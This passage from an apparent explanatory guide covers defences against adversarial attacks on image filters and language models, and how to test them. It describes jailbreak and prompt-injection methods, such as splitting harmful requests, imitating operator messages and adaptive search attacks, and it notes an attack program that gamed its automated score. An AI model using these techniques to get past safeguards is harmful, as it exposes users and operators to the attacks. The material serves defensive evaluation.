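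A third explanation is that, in a space with many dimensions, a region that takes up only a small share of the space can be close to almost every point. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A typical input then lies about 100 units from the centre. If a model gets 1 percent of such inputs wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within about 2.3 units of an error, whatever shape the error region has. Moving an input that far, with the change spread evenly, alters each coordinate by only about 0.023. On this view, even rare errors are close to nearly every input, so a repair that leaves any errors also leaves adversarial examples.

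The calculation for random numbers may not apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. It also doesn't explain why adversarial training helps as much as it does, since the number of pixels stays the same. And it doesn't measure how hard the nearby errors are to find, which matters a lot to an attacker with a limited number of queries.

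The three explanations are compatible, and the linear filter combines them because its slopes are constant, its weights come from training, and small effects can add up over its 10,000 inputs. They give the operator different expectations of a repair. If near-linearity is the main cause, flatter slopes around the training pictures should help, at least for small perturbations. If fragile features are the main cause, a repair that works will probably reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, and a supplier who reports no loss should show strong attack results. If geometry is the main cause, the repair can push the nearest errors further away only by making errors much rarer overall.

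## Choosing a fix and knowing what it covers

The least invasive fixes add an instruction to the prompt or put a filter around the model without changing its weights. Others retrain the weights, either on known attacks or on new ones generated during training. Certified methods also change how the system computes its answer, so one can prove that a limited change to the input will not change the answer. Fixes that change more of the system usually take more resources, but they do not always protect better.

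### Instructions in the prompt

A developer can tell a language model, in the prompt, to ignore any instructions in the material it processes. This takes minutes, needs no training and adds only a few tokens to each request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests several such instructions on Gemini 2.0, Google's language model. In the main test, the user mentions a passport number and later asks for a summary of a shared calendar event that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the model copies the passport number into the event. Attack programs wrote the event's text, tried it on the model and kept improving it. When the model had no defence, one of these programs, TAP, found a text that worked in every test conversation. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

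Most of the instructions helped only slightly, including one that came before the event's text and described prompt injection with examples. A warning against revealing private information, placed after the text, worked much better. It cut TAP's success rate to 10.8 percent, even though TAP searched for attacks with the warning in place. The position of the instruction seems to matter a great deal, although the two instructions also differed in wording.

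The warning also forbids actions a user may want, such as sending a passport number to a hotel. It mentions only one kind of harm, so there is little reason to expect it to stop an attack that deletes the event. When the warning fails, the system raises no alarm, and the operator finds out from a log of the model's actions or from a victim.

### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. Because it doesn't change the model, requests that pass the filter get the same answers as before, but any attack it misses can still exploit the original weakness.

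Simple filters miss many attacks. Google's researchers tested one that blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a low probability. They set it to block 1 percent of harmless texts, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The TAP attack uses ordinary sentences, so their perplexity isn't unusually high.

Anthropic has built much stronger filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The developers write a list, called a constitution, of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Programs translate and paraphrase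 these and combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and the developers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer token by token as the model generates it and can stop it partway. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data.

About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a field. Nobody submitted one that answered all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One submission appeared to succeed, but it relied on a fault in the installation, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter was triggered. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for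 a public service.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they provide little evidence of how well this version would resist human attackers.

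*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found ways around the first design. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other. But the loss varied, and an attacker might find a trick that weakens the model less.

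The new design has an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made attacks harder but took 50 percent more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by screening all traffic with a lighter first stage and sending only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes numbers that the protected model has already computed, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

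The table compares the four systems. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
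| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result for a filter that uses so little compute. But a single flaw gives only an imprecise estimate, compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 flaws per thousand attempts, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the first generation. These attackers were also probably not the strongest. They found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

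Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent, measured on traffic in December 2025, with the 0.38 percent reported a year earlier. But their first-generation system refused only 0.073 percent, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design.

These figures apply to a filter for one field of dangerous knowledge. An operator who copies the method for another purpose has to write a new constitution and repeat the test attacks. The operator will hear about excessive blocking from users who were wrongly refused, but a missed attack may leave no trace.

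### Fine-tuning on known attacks

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Google's researchers used it to make Gemini 2.5 more resistant to prompt injection:

1. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information.
2. Attack programs found planted texts that worked, and another program turned these into many thousands of variants.
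3. For each successful attack, the researchers produced a safe response by adding the warning to the prompt. They kept only responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.
4. They trained the model to give such responses without the warning, and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

They first tested the result on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92 percent of the time on the old model and succeeded 18 percent of the time on the new one. Then the researchers had the attack programs search for new attacks against Gemini 2.5. TAP's attacks succeeded 53.6 percent of the time when the planted text was in an e-mail and 94.6 percent when it was in a calendar event.

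The training had included the e-mail tool but not the calendar, which may explain some of the difference between those two results. That difference in training can't explain the gap between 18 and 94.6 percent, because the 1,799 old attacks also used tools left out of training. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since 18 percent is an average over many attacks and 94.6 percent is the result for the best attack found. But an attacker can also choose the best attack, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk. Researchers have since broken twelve published defences for language models by adapting their attacks in this way.

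Fine-tuning lowered the average success rate over the three attack programs and both tools from about 89 percent to 42 percent. The success rate of one program, which appends random tokens to its texts, fell from 74.8 percent to 4.2 percent with e-mail, and the program failed completely with the calendar. Judging by its score on a public leaderboard, the model also kept its general ability. But in the calendar test, the warning alone had protected the older model far better than fine-tuning alone protected the newer one. Fine-tuning and the warning together lowered TAP's success rate to 6.2 percent. An operator who has fine-tuned a model should therefore still consider the cheaper fixes.

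The linear picture filter described earlier shows why a list of known attacks is a weak basis for a repair. Suppose engineers retrain the filter, which has 10,000 weights *wᵢ*, so that 1,000 known noise patterns no longer affect its total. Each pattern gives one linear equation that the weights must satisfy. That leaves at least 9,000 of the 10,000 dimensions free, so the filter can still learn to recognise violence in many different ways. An attacker who knows the new weights and may change each pixel by up to ε can then calculate a new pattern that lowers the total by ε·Σ|*wᵢ*|, which is zero only if every weight is zero. The repaired filter would pass a test on all 1,000 known patterns but could still be as easy to fool as before. Developers met a similar problem over several rounds of retraining a Go program.

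### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the list with an attacker that searches again at every step. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, credit the leading form of it to work by Madry and others in 2017. With θ for the weights, the aim is to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ], subject to |δ*ᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i*.

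E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and solving the outer minimum gives weights that do well even against the attacker's best attack.

For the linear filter, the inner problem can be solved exactly, because the best attack always moves the total by ε·Σ|*wᵢ*| in the wrong direction. Training against this attack therefore favours filters with a small Σ|*wᵢ*|, such as the earlier one with only 100 non-zero weights. An attacker could change that filter's total by only a tenth as much.

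A deep network has no such formula, so the training program approximates the worst perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search described earlier. For each batch of pictures, the program starts from a random perturbation within the limit, runs the search, often for ten steps, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures.

Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so using ten steps makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. Developers have tried to reduce this by using one large attack step instead. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one strong fast method collapsed in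 half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.45 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In that comparison, only a multi-step method that needed several times as much computation did better. The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse, so the operator should ask for test results against an attack with more steps than the one used in training.

The fix covers the kind of change the training program searched for. A photo filter trained against faint noise may still fail if someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on it.

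### How well adversarial training works

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Its attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, and it tests most models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. The leading model correctly classifies 73.71 percent of attacked pictures and 93.68 percent of untouched ones. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard correctly classifies 94.78 percent of untouched pictures but none of the attacked ones.

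In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a slightly higher robust accuracy of 74.97 percent, with 95.76 percent accuracy on untouched pictures. A 2018 entry from the line of work they credit has a robust accuracy of 44.04 percent. Much of the progress since then has come from larger training sets and longer training. The leaderboard's top model used 300 million synthetic pictures, and Wu and colleagues trained their best model for 10,000 epochs.

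AutoAttack can overstate a model's robustness. The second model on RobustBench scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack but 73.10 percent under an attack adapted to its unusual components, and another model fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent. Wu and colleagues measured their 74.97 percent with AutoAttack alone, so a tailored attack might lower it too. But their network has a standard design, so there is less reason to expect a large drop.

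How much ordinary accuracy a defended model loses depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. The leading defended model is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but that network is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary classifiers, the best of which classifies 99.5 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The leading defended model is 5.8 points behind that classifier and makes about twelve times as many mistakes on untouched pictures. The model by Wu and colleagues is 3.7 points behind the same classifier.

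The average loss of accuracy is larger. Bunzel found that the 98 defended models tested at the same limit on CIFAR-10 were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, where the attacks may change each value by only 4 levels, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. For the photo site, the loss depends on the filter it would otherwise use. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy only slightly if that filter is weak, but if it is among the best available, the site would have to accept more mistakes on honest users' pictures.

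Further gains may also be slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al.) extrapolates from models of different sizes and predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90 percent. It estimates that human accuracy levels off there too, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. The top models are still well below that level. Attacks within the limit succeed against them on roughly one in four pictures, counting those the models get wrong without an attack, and someone with several violent pictures to post needs only one to get through.

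### A certificate from random noise

A model that withstands known attacks, even strong ones, may still fail against a better one. A certificate rules this out for a stated set of perturbations by proving that none of them can change the model's output. It is hard to prove this directly about a network without sacrificing accuracy. For example, one small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent at the usual perturbation limit, but it classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly.

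Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier, *g*, from an ordinary one, *f*. To classify a picture, *g* makes many copies, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs *f* on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Developers also train *f* on noisy pictures, since it would otherwise do badly on the copies.

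Suppose that *f* labels a noisy copy "violent" with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. With two classes, *g* then gives the same label to every picture within a distance of

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99 percent of the curve lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean.

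The proof works because changing the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies labelled "violent" from the others, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. The share of "violent" votes then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the distance moved. As long as this share is above one half, *g* gives the same answer. The proof needs no assumptions about *f*, so it applies to networks of any size.

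With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. After a change of 0.5, at least 91 percent of the votes are still "violent", and after a change of 1.0, at least 63 percent are. At 1.16, the votes could split evenly.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a deep network, so the operator estimates it from samples. If 688 noisy copies all get the label "violent", *p* is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence. If some copies get the other label, the operator needs more copies for the same guarantee. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. At that speed, a million uploads would take about three and a half years. Predicting a label from 100 copies, without certifying a distance, took 0.15 seconds. But *g* declines to answer if the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to cause this with a change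 within the certified distance.

The certified distance is also small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Spreading the certified distance of 1.16 evenly over them changes each value by 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003, which is about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. An attacker who may change every value by 4 levels can move the picture a distance of 6.1, more than five times the certified limit. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3 or 1.73, which also exceeds the limit.

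Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model both classifies correctly and can certify to a given distance. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a distance of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Longer distances need more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise, so accuracy on untouched pictures also fell, from 67 percent to 57 and then 44. The same type of network averaged 75.9 percent without noise in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. For a photo site, this would mean many more mistakes in return for protection against changes that are mostly too faint to see.

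### Certificates against patches

Attackers in the physical world may find it easier to put a sticker on an object than to alter every pixel slightly. An adversarial patch is a region of the picture where the attacker can change anything, and certificates against patches need a different proof from certificates against slight changes to every pixel.

One method makes copies of the picture, each with a blank mask in a different place, so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. Suppose the model labels every masked copy of a clean picture correctly, and an attacker then adds a patch that makes it mislabel the whole picture. A copy whose mask hides the patch is identical to a masked copy of the clean picture, so it still gets the correct label. That label differs from the one for the whole picture, which triggers a warning whatever the patch contains.

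*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier detectors could not certify one in four ImageNet pictures. They fail, for instance, when the model gives different labels to masked copies of the same clean picture. The paper's method, HiCert, can certify many of these pictures if the model has low confidence in the wrong labels. For patches covering 2 percent of the picture, it reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 points to 0.1. HiCert also warns when the model has low confidence in its label for any masked copy, so a moderator will have to check some harmless pictures. It only detects attacks, so somebody still has to find the right label.

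Voting methods are designed to keep the answer correct despite a patch. Suppose the photo filter classifies 25 narrow strips of a picture separately, giving 20 votes for "violent" and 5 for "harmless". If a patch can touch at most 4 strips, the worst result is 16 votes to 9, and the picture stays blocked. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to models that return a ranked list of labels. Its method, CostCert, certifies that the correct label stays among the first *k*. With patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert kept up to 57.3 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet, where an earlier method, PatchGuard, had dropped to zero. A filter with only two labels needs the harder guarantee for *k* = 1, because both labels are always among the first two.

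CostCert's proof assumes exactly one patch. In the example with 25 strips, two patches could change 8 votes, making the result 12 to 13. Faint noise over the whole picture touches every strip, so the vote guarantees nothing against it. The noise certificate with a distance of 1.16 doesn't cover changing even one pixel from black to white. Retraining the filter can change how it labels the strips or the noisy copies, so its developers have to recompute every certificate for the new version.

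Patch certificates also start from a clean picture with a known label. The site has such pictures in its test set, but it doesn't know the correct label of a new upload or whether someone has already added a patch to it. A certified accuracy of 75 percent therefore means that the guarantee would hold for about three in four pictures like those in the test set. The share could be much lower if users start posting scenes from a new video game.

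## Testing the fix against attackers who know about it

Most fixes come without a certificate, so the operator has to judge them by trying to break them. The result means little unless the testers use adaptive attacks, which are designed around knowledge of how the fix works. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most of the attacks developed against its predecessor but usually failed against the best new one.

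Security engineers test a fix against attackers who know how it works because designs leak, suppliers advertise them, and a patient attacker can work out much of the rest by sending inputs and watching what happens. Once attackers have learned about a training method, it is also harder to replace than a leaked password.

### The steps of a test

The photo site's operator, or an outside team, could test a repaired filter as follows:

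1. Write down the threat model. The site's attacker can change every pixel, sees only whether the site blocks a picture, can open new accounts to get more attempts, and knows roughly how the supplier repaired the filter. The attacker wins if a picture gets through and people can still recognise the violence in it.
2. Replay the reported attack and all other known ones. If any still works, the supplier has more to do before the other steps are worth the money.
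3. Design attacks for this particular fix. The testers read its documentation and code, work out which part stops the old attack, and look for a way round that part.
4. Raise the search budget until the success rate levels off. Then restart the search from other points or switch methods, because a search can also level off when it gets stuck.
5. Add human testers, tell them how the fix works, and pay them for successful attacks.
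6. Measure the harm to ordinary use, such as wrongly blocked pictures and slower uploads.
7. Report every attack tried, the number of attempts, the access the testers had and every success, so that others can repeat the test on the next version.

Suppliers often stop after the second step, but its results can mislead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, resisted every known prompt injection in a test with connectors, which link the model to other services. The security firm Gray Swan later tested the same model on different scenarios, and attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in an estimated 27.0 percent of cases.

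Replaying old attacks can also make the newest model look more secure than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attack programs wrote to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of the high-risk biology prompts, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3 percent. Half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned that program's style. But some of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts, since they were aimed at Astra's predecessors and nobody had yet searched for prompts that defeat Astra.

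OpenAI also ran tests in which attackers could adjust to the model's answers, and it gave outside testers more information than customers get, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Operators with small budgets can do the same. The extra information saves testers some of the time a real attacker would spend probing, which matters when a supplier can search far more than its customers can. OpenAI, for example, says it used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

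The sixth step is needed because a filter that blocks every upload would withstand any attack and so pass the other steps. OpenAI notes that some of the jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may be high because it refuses more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### When the attack is broken and the defence looks strong

Suppose the supplier protects the earlier example's linear picture filter by rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth before the filter computes its sum. A tester then runs the usual step-by-step search. A tiny change to a pixel rarely changes its rounded value, so the slope of the loss is zero nearly everywhere and the search has no direction to follow. The tester finds no adversarial examples and reports that the filter is as accurate under attack as without one.

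Rounding leaves the filter as easy to fool as before. The attacker ignores the rounding, reads from the weights which way to move each pixel, and moves it by 0.01. If pixel values are spread evenly, about one pixel in ten crosses a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by 0.1 after rounding. The average change is still 0.01 per pixel, so the total falls by about 2 and the probability of violence drops from 73 to 27 percent, as it did without rounding.

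Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients in 2018. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. To get past a step such as rounding, their attack runs the real model forwards but replaces that step with a smooth substitute when it computes the slopes. If a defence changes each input randomly, the attacker can average the slopes over many random draws.

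Several results should make an operator suspect the attack before crediting the defence:

- The attack still fails on some pictures when the testers remove the limit on the perturbation. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture, so a working attack would always succeed.
- Random changes fool the model where the search found nothing.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs does better than one that uses its weights.
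- One large step does better than many small ones.
- The success rate was still rising when the testers stopped.
- The testers took an attack built for another defence and did not change it.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none of the defences published in 2017 had been tested this way by their designers, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of the newer defences from leading conferences, including two that combined several models. The attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and most of the defences gave no extra robustness.

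They needed no new techniques for this, and their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others had searched for the wrong thing. If the photo site adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, a search that only lowers the filter's violence score may keep producing pictures that the detector rejects, however long it runs. An attacker can instead choose a harmless picture and alter the violent one until both produce nearly the same numbers in an inner layer of the network. A detector that relies on those numbers can then hardly tell the two pictures apart.

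One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the model's scores change abruptly and their slopes carry no useful information. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only the model's outputs, not the slopes, can work better against some defences of this sort.

They also looked at defences combined with adversarial training. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the model's real errors. An operator who is offered two fixes together should therefore also ask for test results for each one separately.

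Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. That would make a trustworthy test expensive, since skilled people would have to work on each product individually. Attack programs based on language models have since weakened this conclusion.

### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, language model researchers were repeating the older mistakes. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of known jailbreaks or injections, or ran a standard attack program with a small budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve such defences, most of which had published attack success rates near zero.

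The twelve defenses work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that look for malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material it read probably caused that action.

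All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring how well they work, keeping the best, and using them to improve the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

- The gradient attack uses the model's slopes to choose which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for language models and used it only against RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write attacks. This attacker had read the description of the defence's method. It made five attempts in each session, saw the response and score after each one, and ran 32 sessions for every case, while training adjusted its weights towards what had worked.
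- The search attack asks a language model to vary earlier attempts, eight at a time. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10, because a plain "failed" would give the search nothing to build on. It had up to 800 queries per case.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

The prompting defences failed against nearly every determined attack. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO, a jailbreak defence, in 98 percent of cases, and the gradient attack succeeded in 96 percent. Defences that trained the model on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2 percent on a fixed test, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It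 often worked by imitating messages from the system's operator, which these models had not learned to resist.

Eight of the comparisons used the same agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search attack |
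|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect when tested only against the fixed attack. PIGuard was also the most resistant to the search attack, which still succeeded 71 percent of the time, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

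The MELON results also give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, it soon found texts that had a different effect in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95 percent. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

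The results also depended on the underlying model. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases. Adding Spotlighting, which had not helped Gemini, lowered that to 47 percent. A simple instruction may therefore help a model that already resists fairly well. But the search ran only once per case and its results varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

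People did better than the programs. At least one participant succeeded against each of the 29 combinations of model and defence that both attacked, while the search attack succeeded against 69 percent. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could try each combination. Among the individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded against 75 percent.

The best attacker's result is more informative for an operator than the average over all participants, which would have been misleading here. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 23.8 percent against the one with PromptGuard. The difference probably arose because different people spent different amounts of effort on the two agents and many submissions came from beginners, not because PromptGuard made the agent easier to attack.

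Nasr and colleagues state several limits. The defences faced different benchmarks, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. The attackers knew the designs and had plenty of computing power, and the search attack used a detector's confidence score, which a deployed service might hide. The study tested whether each defence could be broken, and the results give little idea of how much effort a real attacker would need. One attack program learned to raise its automated score by repeating a phrase many times without producing a real attack, so the researchers checked the successes by hand. They also left out defences that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their test could not have worked against those defences.

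Despite the results, they don't advise discarding detectors, because detectors still stop careless attackers. They object to treating a low score on a fixed list of attacks as evidence that a detector would stop a capable attacker.

### Defences that have held up better

Newer models are much harder to attack. In July 2026, Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, described a challenge to get a secret out of an e-mail agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. Willison sees this as a sign that the developers' training is working, but still advises against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

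Opus 4.6's resistance to injections varied widely by setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed when the model worked in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. An operator therefore needs results for the tools and permissions that the agent will have.

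By mid-2026, the best attack success rates were lower still. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent for its predecessor and 16.5 percent for the best model from another developer. For GPT-6 Astra, released later, OpenAI reported 8.5 percent on a Gray Swan test.

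OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement partly to training against GPT-Red, an attack program that learns by playing against the models it attacks. This fits Nasr and colleagues' argument that training makes a model truly robust only if the attacker keeps searching during training, as it does in adversarial training for images. OpenAI found that GPT-Red also outperformed human testers, defeating GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of injection scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the humans. People had done better than programs in the 2025 competition, but after this result, an operator who can afford only one can no longer assume that people are the better choice.

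These scores warrant caution. OpenAI used GPT-Red both for training and for some of its tests, and a model may learn to resist one attacker's methods but not others'. Gray Swan's test is more independent, but the version OpenAI used consists of 1,810 attacks selected from earlier competitions, so it measures how well old attacks work on a new model, even when it allows 15 of them per scenario.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how vulnerable models remain when attackers adapt. It describes automated attacks on three Claude models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. To avoid scoring errors, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request with a fixed recipe hardly worked any more, and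 most of the remaining successes came from programs that kept revising their attacks in response to the model's answers.

### What a test score implies

Suppose the photo site's testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success at all would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If the attack's true success rate is 1 percent, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 4.9 percent. So if all 300 fail, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent. In general, *n* attempts without a success put the upper limit at about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes.

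The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation, the true success rate of attacks in such scenarios could still be as high as 2.3 percent. At that rate, a browser agent that visits thousands of hostile pages would fail many times.

The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively run ten tests, and their limit is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. The 6,000 attempts on Willison's e-mail agent had the same weakness, since they all had one target and many were probably similar.

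The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. This is why the linear filter could pass a million tests with random noise and still be easy to fool.

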